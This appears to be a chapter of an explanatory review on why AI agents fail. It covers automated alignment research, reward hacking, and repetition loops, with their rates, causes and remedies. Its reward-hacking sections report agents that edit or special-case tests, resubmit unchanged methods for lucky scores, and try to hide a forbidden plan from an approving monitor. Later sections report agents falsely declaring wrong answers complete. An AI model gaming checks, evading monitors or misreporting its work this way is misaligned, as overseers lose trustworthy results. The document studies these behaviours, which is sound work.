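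The leading methods beat the untrained model on all ten behaviors, even on an extra benchmark the agents never saw. But when Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

The comparison with people is less convincing. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviors, and the agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it. If random variation in scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 5 points above their average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

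The agents could train a model for half an hour, get a score and drop the idea if it failed, so they did not need to be good at judging in advance which ideas would work. An agent that judges ideas poorly can still make progress if it can test them quickly, but not if each test takes months or nobody knows what to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that progress may be slower on failures that appear only after days of agent work, because each experiment would take much longer.

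But agents can fail even when they have a score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents could measure their progress and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the published method's gain. Small adjustments to known methods may have been enough for the ten behaviors but not for matching a new technique. The agents working on those behaviors had mostly settled on one familiar kind of method for each, such as preference training, which they used in 95% of their attempts to reduce power-seeking.

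Agents have also tried whole research projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on an experiment in which agents had six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' human authors rejected both results. One recurring problem was poor backtracking from dead ends. The findings are tentative because the experiment covered only two papers.

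When no check exists, errors may also go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-run safety research could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. GPT-6 Astra's misread pilot experiment is a small example, though the graders noticed the mistake.

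### Passing the check by cheating

Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where the reward is the score a model is trained to raise. An agent could hack the date-parser tests by adding a line that returns 31 December 2026 whenever the input is one of the three test strings. All three tests would pass, but the function still could not read any other date with slashes.

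The earlier mistake of putting month-first before day-first was not reward hacking, because that agent was trying to write a working parser.

Agents can exploit a check even when it has no obvious hole. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents produced (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If scores again vary by about 2 points, the best of ten submissions would look about 3 points better without any improvement in the method. Other agents wrote training data that imitated the benchmarks, or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor, a model that had to approve each method's code before it could run. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating.

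*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating directly by changing the tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written request. The tasks come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. One version alters the expected answer in a single test, and another adds a test that requires a different answer to the same input. An agent that follows the request must fail, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate.

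GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one altered test. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, or redefined equality between values. Some programs counted how often a test had called them so that they could return a different result for the same input the second time.

Some of this behavior can be defended, because an agent could reasonably decide that when a request and a test disagree, the test is what the user really wants. That defense doesn't work for the contradictory tests, since no ordinary function can return two answers to one input. GPT-5 still passed 54% of those SWE-bench tasks, but the rate dropped to 9% when the researchers let it stop and flag the task for a person. Much of the cheating therefore seems to depend on whether the agent has another acceptable way to end the run.

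### Do agents cheat more on tasks they cannot solve?

Cheating should make up a larger share of apparent successes on harder tasks, even if agents are no more inclined to cheat. Let p be the probability that an agent solves a task honestly, and c the probability that it cheats successfully if it has not solved it. The share of passing results that are cheats is

(1 − p)c / (p + (1 − p)c)

This is the formula for faulty checks again, with cheating as the source of the wrong answers. If c is always 10%:

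| Chance of an honest solution | Runs that pass by cheating | Share of passing runs that are cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 0% | 10% | 100% |

An agent with the same habits on every task would therefore seem to cheat nine times as often on the hard tasks as on the easy ones, only because it has more chances to.

There is little evidence on whether c itself rises with difficulty. In *ImpossibleBench*, models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks than on the shorter contest problems. Neither kind of task could be passed honestly, so the gap can't come from a difference in honest passes. But the SWE-bench tasks also gave agents many more files to edit, and so more ways to cheat. Finding a way around a test also takes skill, and stronger models generally cheated more than weaker ones. We would expect the opposite if cheating came only from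 a lack of ability.

The automated researchers' low cheating rate of 2.4% fits the idea that agents cheat less when honest work is still making progress, since their scores kept rising as they tried new methods. A simpler explanation is that the monitor may have made most cheats not worth trying. A better test would give agents easy, hard and impossible versions of the same task, with the same loophole in each, and compare how often they use it in runs where they have not found an honest solution.

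## How often do agents loop, and on which tasks?

An agent that can't solve a task and doesn't cheat may keep repeating itself, as the agents of 2022 and 2023 did. How often newer agents do this depends on what counts as a repeat. By one strict definition, seven models that could see their whole record looped in 21–44% of runs on one benchmark, and six of them looped more after compaction. Loops are more common on hard tasks, and runs that contain them fail more often. But plenty of failed runs contain no loop, and many end with the agent submitting a wrong answer as if the task were done.

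### What counts as a loop

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, a study from a team based mostly at Google, give an exact definition. A step is a loop if the agent has already made the same tool call earlier in the run and got the same observation back. In symbols, let aₜ be the tool call at step t and oₜ the observation it returns. Each step then has a signature,

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

where κ puts the call into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or in the order of the arguments don't matter. Step t is a loop if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. The two observations must match character for character. A single loop is enough for the whole run to count as a looping run, and the loop rate is the share of such runs.

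In one example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool found the next unvisited server, and another marked a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, found the server at that position, and then did some other work without marking it. Later it ran the same search twice more and got the same server both times. Those two searches are loops, because nothing had changed that could alter the result. The agent eventually marked the server as visited, which it could have done after the first search.

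The repeats don't have to be consecutive, and the agent in the example got out without help, so this kind of loop is much milder than an agent being stuck for hours.

Because the observation must also match, the definition doesn't count the date-parser agent's three test runs as loops. Chen and colleagues call a repeated call that returns something new a productive repeat. They also counted three other patterns in Qwen3-8B's runs:

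- In a near-repeat, the agent calls the same tool with different arguments and gets the same result, or changes the arguments only slightly.
- In an alternation, the agent switches an argument from A to B and back to A within three calls.
- In a redundant observation, a different action returns text that the agent already has in its context.

The table's last column gives an odds ratio for runs without compaction. A value of 2 means the odds of failing (failures divided by successes) were twice as high in runs with the pattern as in runs without it.

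| Pattern | Runs containing it, full record | Runs containing it, with compaction | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loop | 29% | 57% | 1.62 |
| Near-repeat | 76% | 78% | 0.68 |
| Alternation | 3% | 3% | 3.10 |
| Redundant observation | 52% | 56% | 0.69 |
| Productive repeat | 30% | 39% | 2.00 |

Near-repeats occurred in about three-quarters of runs, and those runs failed less often than runs without them. Trying a slightly different search is often useful, so counting near-repeats as loops would flag a lot of productive work. Alternation had the strongest link with failure, but it was rare, so its odds ratio is uncertain.

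The strict definition still produces false positives and false negatives. If an agent waiting for a server to restart checks its status five times and gets "still starting" each time, the last four checks count as loops, although waiting was the right thing to do. Many test programs print how long they took, so the output of two identical test runs would differ by a few hundredths of a second, and the definition would miss the repeat. Reopening a file also counts as a loop if the text is unchanged, but the agent may need that text again if the harness has removed it from the context during compaction.

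### Loop rates by model

Most of the measurements in *DeLoop* come from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks an agent solves through a series of tool calls. In the runs with compaction, the harness summarized the record whenever it passed 4,096 tokens for the Qwen models, or 1,400 for the Gemini models. All the failure rates in the table come from these runs.

| Model | Loop rate, full record | Loop rate, with compaction | Looping runs that failed | Other runs that failed |
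|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not given | Not given | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 47.6% | 11.7% |

Averaged over the six models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without loops. But more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping runs still succeeded.

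A larger model did not reliably loop less. Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, looped in 26.0% of runs with the full record and 38.5% with compaction. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model from Meta, looped most often with the full record, in 44.0% of runs. It was the only model that did not loop more with compaction (43.7%).

These compaction limits are very low. A coding agent can fill 4,096 tokens by opening one long file, and commercial harnesses let the context grow much longer before they summarize it. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit for Qwen3-8B to 2,048 tokens, its loop rate rose to 64.7%, so a higher limit would probably reduce looping. But these runs stopped after at most 30 turns, while commercial agents work for hundreds of steps and so have more chances to loop. The CodeGym rates therefore can't be applied to everyday coding work.

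How often an agent loops depends at least as much on the kind of task as on the model. Qwen3-8B looped in 22.4% of its attempts at BrowseComp-Plus, a set of web research questions. With compaction, it looped in 55.2% of household games in ALFWorld, 73.7% of tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and 96.5% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. Its success rates on these three fell in the same order, from 37.3% to 7.0% to 3.5%. Each of the three has its own rule for detecting repeats, so the exact differences between their loop rates are unreliable.

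### Removing the record of a call

Compaction might increase looping because it removes evidence of what the agent has already done. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 300 points from Qwen3-8B's runs, each after a compaction and just before the agent chose its next action. They made two versions of the context at each point, one with the most recent completed call and its observation and one without them. The model then chose its next action eight times from each version.

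The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was removed. Nothing else differed between the two versions, so removing the record caused the extra repeats.

In a second test, the researchers used 150 points where the agent had looped. These were harder cases, and the model repeated the call 16.5% of the time even with the record present, compared with 53.3% without it. When the context said instead that the agent had proposed the call but not run it, the model made the call 73.9% of the time, about as often as before it first ran the call (73.7%). The model was therefore held back by a record that the agent had run the call and seen the result, not just planned it.

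Missing records explain the loops that compaction adds, but not the ones that were there already. Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of its compacted runs. In 25.2% of all compacted runs, the agent repeated a call whose full text was still in its context, so a missing record can't explain the repetition. That share is close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full record. In the other 32.1%, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had summarized, and some of these repeats may have been reasonable attempts to recover lost information.

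Even with more careful summaries, in which the harness kept an explicit list of the agent's actions, Qwen3-8B still looped in 52.0–62.7% of runs, depending on the form of the list.

### Loops on easy and hard tasks

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to see how difficulty affects looping, because it tests models on one game at three levels of difficulty. The model starts at one Wikipedia page and must reach another by following links, using at most 30 clicks. At each step, it receives the title of the current page, up to 50 links, and a list of the pages it has visited so far. The shortest possible route takes three or four clicks in the easy games, five or six in the medium ones, and seven or eight in the hard ones.

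Here a game contains a loop if the model visits any page more than once. This definition is broader than the one in *DeLoop* because it includes ordinary backtracking, in which the model returns to a page to try a different link.

| Difficulty | Model | Games with a loop | Looping games that the model still won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 62% |
| Medium | Kimi K2 | 73% | 29% |
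| Medium | Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 17% |
| Hard | Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 10% |
| Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 12% |

Gemini 3 Pro seldom looped on easy games and usually recovered when it did, but it looped in most hard games and rarely recovered. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest recovery rate of any model on the hard games, at 12%. Weaker models also repeated their loops more times. In an average hard game, GPT-5 Nano visited the page it returned to most about seven times.

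Gemini 3 escaped a loop in one game but not in another. In the first, the target was Ionides, a family of art collectors in London. At step 9 the model clicked from the Parthenon page to Athens, reasoning that Athens would lead to the British Museum and then to London. At step 15 it was back at the Parthenon and chose Athens again, for nearly the same reason. When it returned to the Parthenon at step 26, it noted that it had been stuck in a loop, chose Ephesus instead, and won before reaching the click limit.

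The second target was Rojhuwas, a village in northern India. By step 8 the model had reached Rewari, the headquarters of the right district. It then clicked on Bawal, the part of the district that contains the village, expecting to find a list of villages. Rojhuwas was not among the links there, so the model returned to Rewari to look for a list on that page. Apart from a few short detours, it went back and forth between the two pages until the game ended at step 30. Each click made sense on its own, and the mistake is visible only in the sequence, which the model had throughout as a list of visited pages.

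These results date from early 2026. In the same study, the newer Gemini 3.1 won 29% of the hard games, up from 23% for Gemini 3, so even the best models of that time did not win most of them.

### Do loops cause failure?

Task difficulty could explain why agents fail more often in runs where they loop, even if loops do no harm, because hard tasks may make both looping and failure more likely. Suppose an agent loops in 20% of runs and fails in 10% on the easy half of a benchmark, and loops in 70% and fails in 70% on the hard half. Suppose also that looping and failure are unrelated within each half. Over the whole benchmark, 57% of looping runs would still fail, compared with 26% of the others. This gap is about as large as the average one in *DeLoop*.

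Longer runs are also more likely to include a loop. If an agent has a 2% chance of repeating itself at every step, it will loop at least once in 18% of 10-step runs and 64% of 50-step runs. Failed runs are often long because agents stop when they succeed and otherwise keep trying.

Looping and losing are unusually closely linked in the Wikipedia game. A game can be won in four clicks, but a losing game always lasts for all 30. Gemini 3 looped in 13% of easy games and lost 38% of those, or about 5% of all easy games. Since it won 95% of the easy games, almost every game it lost contained a loop. It also won every hard game in which it didn't loop. Ziomek and colleagues find that, across models, each additional percentage point of looping goes with about one point less success, and they take this as evidence that models replan badly. The traces support that reading, but the correlation would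 also appear if models got lost and wandered until they ran out of clicks.

The CodeGym runs show signs of the same problem. Qwen3-8B's looping runs had 10.5 more actions on average than its other runs, but only 6.5 of their actions were loops. The other four or so extra actions were new work, which suggests that these tasks were longer or harder to begin with. Productive repeats return new information, yet they had a higher odds ratio for failure than loops did (2.00 against 1.62), so repetition of any kind seems to be partly a sign of a difficult run.

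A better test of whether loops cause failure is to stop them and see whether success improves. Qwen3-8B succeeded in about 25% of its compacted runs and about 32% of those without a loop. If loops caused the whole difference, preventing them should raise its success rate to around 32%. Chen and colleagues tried this with software that blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. The success rate stayed at 25.3%. The test is imperfect because the agent kept proposing repeats and each blocked call still used up a turn.

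They also trained the model to avoid loops, which doesn't have that drawback. The loop rate fell to 6.1% and the agent needed about a third as many steps, but its success rate was still only 25.9%. For this model, loops wasted a lot of computing but prevented few successes, if any.

Larger models gained more from the same training. Success rose from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. One plausible explanation is that a weak model still can't solve the task when it stops looping, while a stronger one can use the steps it saves. But the training may also have improved these models in other ways, so we can't attribute the gain to fewer loops alone.

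### Other ways that failed runs end

An agent can also fail by declaring success too soon, giving up on a task it could have finished, or using up its budget without repeating itself. To compare these failures, researchers need a common list, such as the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). MAST has 14 kinds of failure, drawn from more than 1,600 agent runs. They include step repetition, premature termination (stopping too early), unawareness of termination conditions (not recognizing when to stop) and incorrect verification (poor or missing checks on the result).

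*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs on IT-Bench, in which agents look for the causes of faults in a company's computer systems. The runs used Gemini-3-Flash, which did best by far, and two open models, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B.

Repetition did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, and Gemini-3-Flash repeated itself less when it failed than when it succeeded. Sebin and colleagues suggest that iteration is a normal part of the work, since an engineer may check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. MAST's category is probably also broad enough to include near-repeats, which were common in successful CodeGym runs too.

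Bad stopping decisions were a better sign of failure. In Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs, incorrect verification was 52% more common than in its successful ones. The model often found the right signals but ended the run before confirming them. Kimi-K2 had trouble in both directions. Its failures showed increases of 46% in stopping too early and 43% in not recognizing when to stop. (The article does not make clear whether these are relative increases or percentage points.)

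Kimi-K2 also got stuck in a way that a rule that flags exact repeats could easily miss. In roughly a quarter of its failed runs, it drifted from the task, often because a tool call returned a minor error and the agent began debugging its own scripts instead of investigating the fault. An agent in that state may make a new call at every step without getting closer to the answer.

Looping is not prominent in broader surveys either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combined 27 papers on agent failures and sorted the results into six groups, none of which is repetition. The closest is the decline in performance as a long run fills the context.

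In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs from the KAMI benchmark by hand, 300 each from Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. The agents created files, copied lines of text, analyzed tables and queried databases, with a limit of 20 turns.

One of the clearest loops occurred on one of the easiest tasks, creating a folder with two empty files in it. Granite 4 Small, a 32-billion-parameter model from IBM, left out the last closing brace of its tool call, and the harness returned an error saying that it had found no valid call and requesting better formatting. The agent tried 19 more times, sometimes resending the same text and sometimes changing other details. Halfway through, it switched to a different tool, but it never added the brace. The model was able to do the task, since it succeeded in the other 29 runs, so restarting from the beginning would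 almost certainly have worked.

Most of Granite's failures were different. When asked to count the customers in a table and calculate their average age, it failed all 30 times, mainly because it estimated the answers from reading the table instead of running a short program, then recorded the estimates as results. In four of its 11 failures on a database task, it gave up early, reporting that a necessary table was missing although the database contained everything it needed.

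DeepSeek V3.1 was much more reliable, and false completion made up an even larger share of its failures. By Roig's counts, it failed 39 of its 300 runs, and in nearly all of those 39 it submitted a wrong answer as finished work. In some cases, the company in the question wasn't in the database, so the correct answer was zero, but the agent reported the figures of a company with a similar name. Such a run doesn't look stuck, because the agent makes a few sensible calls, gets no errors and stops.

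How an agent fails therefore depends partly on what the task lets it see and do. In the Wikipedia game, the model can't declare victory or resign, so it can lose only by running out of clicks. Granite's missing brace produced an error message at every turn, which kept the run going. Nothing in the table of customers showed that an estimate was wrong, and the run ended with a false completion. A low loop rate can therefore mean either that an agent is solving its tasks or that it is wrongly reporting them as complete.

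## Why do agents repeat an action that has just failed?

An agent may repeat a call because it has lost the record of the first one, for example through compaction. But Qwen3-8B also repeated calls whose full text was still in its context, and Granite 4 Small left out the same closing brace 20 times even though the error message was in its context. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such repeats, each with different predictions.

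| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The model copies the failed call from its context | Removing the text of the call reduces repeats |
| The model can't make use of the error message | Clearer messages reduce repeats |
| Training left the right action less likely than an easy, repetitive one | Small models loop more, as do models on hard problems, and some randomness helps |
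| The harness keeps calling the model without a limit | The fault is visible in the harness's code |
| The agent has no better action to offer | Preventing repeats does not raise the success rate |

Several of these causes can operate in the same run.

### Copying the failed call

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether the usual record of a failure, the exact call followed by the error message, makes a model less likely to repeat the call.

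Let C be the context before the attempt, a the call that fails, and o the error message. The probability that the model writes a after reading C is π(a | C). The corrective gain is the log-probability of the failed call before the failure minus its log-probability afterward:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

If G is positive, the record discourages the call. If G is negative, the record makes the call more likely.

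Gumaan measured G in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, all tiny by current standards. Most tests used a simulated office with 12 tools, for jobs such as finding a contact or adding a calendar event. Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, for instance by dropping a required argument or pluralizing a tool's name, so that every model faced the same mistakes.

The gain was negative for all six models, and for each model it was negative in at least 90% of cases. It averaged −17.38 (in natural logarithms), or about −1.03 per token, so the record made each token in the call about 2.8 times as likely, on average. The per-token figure was similar when three of the models repaired short Python programs and saw Python's real error messages.

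Any long string is very improbable, so even a large rise in its probability may not matter in practice. Gumaan therefore also compared the probabilities of four candidate actions: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. On average, the failed call's share of the total rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. The last column below shows how often, after the failure, the model would have written the same call token for token if it always chose the most likely next token. Before the failure, this figure was zero for every model.

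| Model | Parameters | Share before failure | Share after failure | Exact repeats after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 billion | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 billion | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

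Nearly all the exact repeats came from the SmolLM2 family, so the effect on what a model writes varies much more across models than the effect on its probabilities.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, o₀, such as "Call recorded." The call is then in the context, but nothing shows whether it worked. This splits the negative of the gain into two terms:

copying term = log π(a | C, a, o₀) − log π(a | C)

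meaning term = log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, o₀)

−G = copying term + meaning term

The copying term measures how much the call's presence alone raises the probability that the model repeats it. The meaning term measures how much the information that the call failed further changes that probability. A model that made good use of error messages would have a strongly negative meaning term.

For SmolLM2-1.7B, the copying term was 11.67 and the meaning term was 2.24, for a total of 13.91. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term was slightly positive in the office tasks, perhaps because an error message names the tool and the argument again. It was slightly negative in the program repairs, so the error did reduce the tendency to repeat the faulty program, but by far too little to offset the copying.

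Changing the wording of the error message had little effect. Cutting it down to a category name or adding a hint about the right argument made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call a second time inside the message raised the call's log-probability by 0.71, and a second identical failure raised it by 3.33.

Copying also made the correct call more likely, since it shares most of its text with the failed one. An equal rise in both would have left the agent's choice unchanged, but the failed call rose much more, gaining 13.12 on the correct one.

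### Four remedies

Gumaan next let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks with at most six steps each, and tried four ways to stop it from repeating itself:

- Describing the failure: the harness replaces the failed call with a short note, for example that an argument to a certain tool was badly formatted.
- Banning the string: the software prevents the model from completing a call that has already failed. It blocks only the last token, so the model can still write a corrected call that begins the same way.
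- Instructing the model: the prompt tells it not to repeat a failed call.
- Deleting the attempt: the harness removes the failed call and its error, and the model tries again.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Describing the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Banning the string | 42% | 8% | 12% |
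| Instructing the model | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deleting the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The ban clearly reduced repeats. The description probably did too, although with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. In the earlier probability measurements, the description removed 76% of the effect, but a bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well. This suggests that the benefit came from leaving the call out rather than from the explanation.

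The instruction had no clear effect on repeats, but the agent solved 14 tasks with it and 10 without it. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why.

Deleting the failed attempt was by far the worst option because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. The model always chose the most likely next token, so the same context led to the same call. Deletion would do less harm if the model chose tokens with some randomness.

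The results for deletion also complicate the paper's main finding. When the harness deleted the attempt, 80% of failed calls were repeats, which is close to the maximum possible in six steps because the first failure can't be a repeat. With the standard record, 31% were repeats. The record therefore made this model less likely to repeat its own mistakes, even though the record of a planted mistake made that mistake more likely. Both can be true because none of the models would have written the planted calls as its first choice, so their probability had plenty of room to rise, whereas a call that the agent has just made was already its first choice. In the *DeLoop* experiments, Qwen3-8B also repeated a call far more often when the researchers removed the record of it. The record seems to help agents avoid repeating their own mistakes, but quoting the call word for word may reduce that benefit.

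### Larger models

Within each family, the larger model copied less and had a milder negative gain, but Gumaan declines to extrapolate to larger models. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can move that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan gives the number only to argue against relying on it.

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied how 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters responded to a failed call. Some of the errors were temporary, such as a dropped connection, so the right response was to repeat the call. In an initial test of six models, Llama-3.1-8B did so in 98% of these cases, but the other five did so in at most 37%. If copying dominated the behavior of those five, we would expect them to retry more often. A weaker copying effect is still possible, because they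 might have made the call even less often without a record of the first attempt.

Whether the models retried depended heavily on where the error appeared in the context. When the software removed the failed exchange and restated the error in the user's earlier message, the same five models repeated the call almost every time. But removing the exchange also led Llama-3.3-70B to retry after errors that no retry could fix. With the ordinary record, it correctly stopped calling the tool in 95% of those cases. It stopped in only 2% when the software removed the exchange and added a note to the earlier message saying that retrying would not help. When the software kept the exchange and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time.

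The model responds very differently to the same words in a different place, so the problem isn't simply that it can't understand the error. Stronger wording didn't help either, as Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool in all 60 test cases after "Do not call any tool again" was added to the note.

Woo and colleagues also cite practitioners who recommend keeping failed actions in the context so the model can see the evidence. Their Llama results support that advice, while Gumaan's results support using a description without the call. A harness developer would have to test both on the model being used.

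### When the right action is harder to learn

Neither of these studies explains why the model preferred the failed action in the first place. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues attribute loops to what a model failed to learn in training. They studied models that repeat text in their written reasoning, not agents that repeat tool calls, but their argument could also apply to such agents.

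Suppose the training data contains n kinds of situation, all equally common. Each has its own correct action, which appears in a share 1 − p of the examples. In the remaining share p, the example shows an easy action that is the same everywhere, such as restating a known fact. A model that can't tell the situations apart can only learn how common each action is overall:

probability of the easy action = p

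probability of each correct action = (1 − p)/n

If p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy action has a probability of 0.30 and each of the five correct actions has a probability of 0.14. Although the training examples show progress 70% of the time, a model that always picks the most likely action will pick the easy one at every step. For a coding agent, the easy action might be to run the tests again, which makes sense in almost any project, while the right edit depends on the details of the bug.

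Pipis and colleagues trained small models to find a route through a network with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The training routes sometimes went back to the start. When the model always chose the most likely step, it kept returning to the start and reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. Shorter branches made the correct choice easier to learn, and the loops disappeared almost entirely.

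Loops also appeared when nothing was hard to learn. In another version, the training routes tried the five branches in random order until one reached the goal, so a perfect model would rate all five equally. The trained model slightly preferred some branches, and these preferences persisted, so it went down the same one or two repeatedly and reached the goal only 44% of the time. Adding some randomness raised the success rate to about 99%.

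Copying can't fully explain these repeats. The model's second choice of branch was the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though it never took its second choice and so had no record of it to copy. Yao and colleagues suspected in 2022 that always choosing the most likely word kept ReAct agents in loops, and this experiment shows one way that could happen.

The same patterns appeared in real reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if it repeated the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. With no randomness in choosing tokens, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose solutions it was trained on, looped in 4%. If the small model had learned the larger one's behavior perfectly, it would have looped no more often. It looped on 51% of the hardest problems and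 13% of the easiest.

Randomness reduced the loops but did not make up for what the model had failed to learn. In a version of the network task that allowed some exploration, a model that chose its steps with ordinary randomness needed 67.4 steps on average, while a perfect learner needed 24.6.

Once a loop has begun, each repetition can also make the next one more likely. The real models became more confident in the next repetition as the loop continued. Similarly, in Gumaan's tests, a second identical failure raised the probability of a third. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by making just 0.1% of the training routes endless loops. The model behaved normally at first, but after a few repetitions the probability of another approached 100%.

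### Reinforcement learning that narrows behavior

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely, which can reduce the range of things a model tries. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on three simple games and a 3-billion-parameter model on a simulated online shop. In a gambling game, the model's reasoning was varied early in training, but later it used the same phrases every time and its performance collapsed. They call this the "Echo Trap".

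In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the model's attempts lost variety before its performance fell. The rewards of different attempts became nearly identical around training step 40, but the average reward did not collapse until step 90. The model did not collapse when Wang and colleagues trained it only on the half of the starting positions where results varied most.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) describes a less visible version called "template collapse". The model's reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next but depends less and less on the task. Developers who measure only how varied the text is will miss this. A model whose reasoning hardly depends on its input would presumably also respond poorly to a new error message.

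Both studies describe reasoning that becomes similar across attempts, so they offer limited evidence about loops. An agent could approach every task in the same way and still never repeat a failed call within a task. A link is plausible, since an agent that has stopped trying alternatives in training will have fewer to fall back on when its usual action fails. But training can also make loops much rarer, as training against them did in *DeLoop*.

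### When wrong observations help

If an agent repeats a failed action because nothing in its situation changes, even false information might break the pattern. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found signs of this using a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Whether one part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent must work out these rules by trial and error to free a particular part.

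The first experiment used a real robot controlled by OpenAI's o1. The model solved 80% of the puzzles whether it saw camera images or received an exact written description of each part's position. It reached 80% after 11 steps with images and after 15 with the description, even though it misread the result of its action 21.7% of the time with images and only 4.9% with the description. There were just ten trials of each kind, so the difference in steps could easily be chance.

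The result was clearer in a simulation with GPT-4o, where the software reversed the reported outcome of each action with a fixed probability, so that a part that had moved might appear not to have. With accurate reports, the agent solved 23.3% of the puzzles. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved roughly 66%, about 2.85 times as many. Its success rate fell again when the share of false reports rose above 40%.

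Zenkri and Brock defined a loop as a sequence of at least three actions that the agent repeated within one trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the agent received accurate reports, and this figure was about 26% lower when 40% of reports were false. Their explanation is that a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the agent sees the same state again and has no new reason to act differently. A false report gives it something different to respond to.

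Noise raised success in the experiment, but the role of loops is less certain. The researchers did not prevent loops separately, and a trial that succeeds early has less time to contain one. If half the reports were false, a single report would carry no information about what had happened, and at 40% it carries very little. An agent that performs best at 40% was probably making poor use of accurate reports. Both models are now old, and Zenkri and Brock caution that newer ones may behave differently.

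### Loops in the harness's code

The harness, rather than the model's preferences, causes some repetition by calling the model again no matter what it replied. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this fault in the source code of 6,549 agent projects. Their tool, IAL-Scan, maps which steps in a project's code can lead back to earlier ones, without running the code. It then looks for cycles that can keep calling a model or lengthening the context, and checks whether each one has a limit on turns, time or cost.

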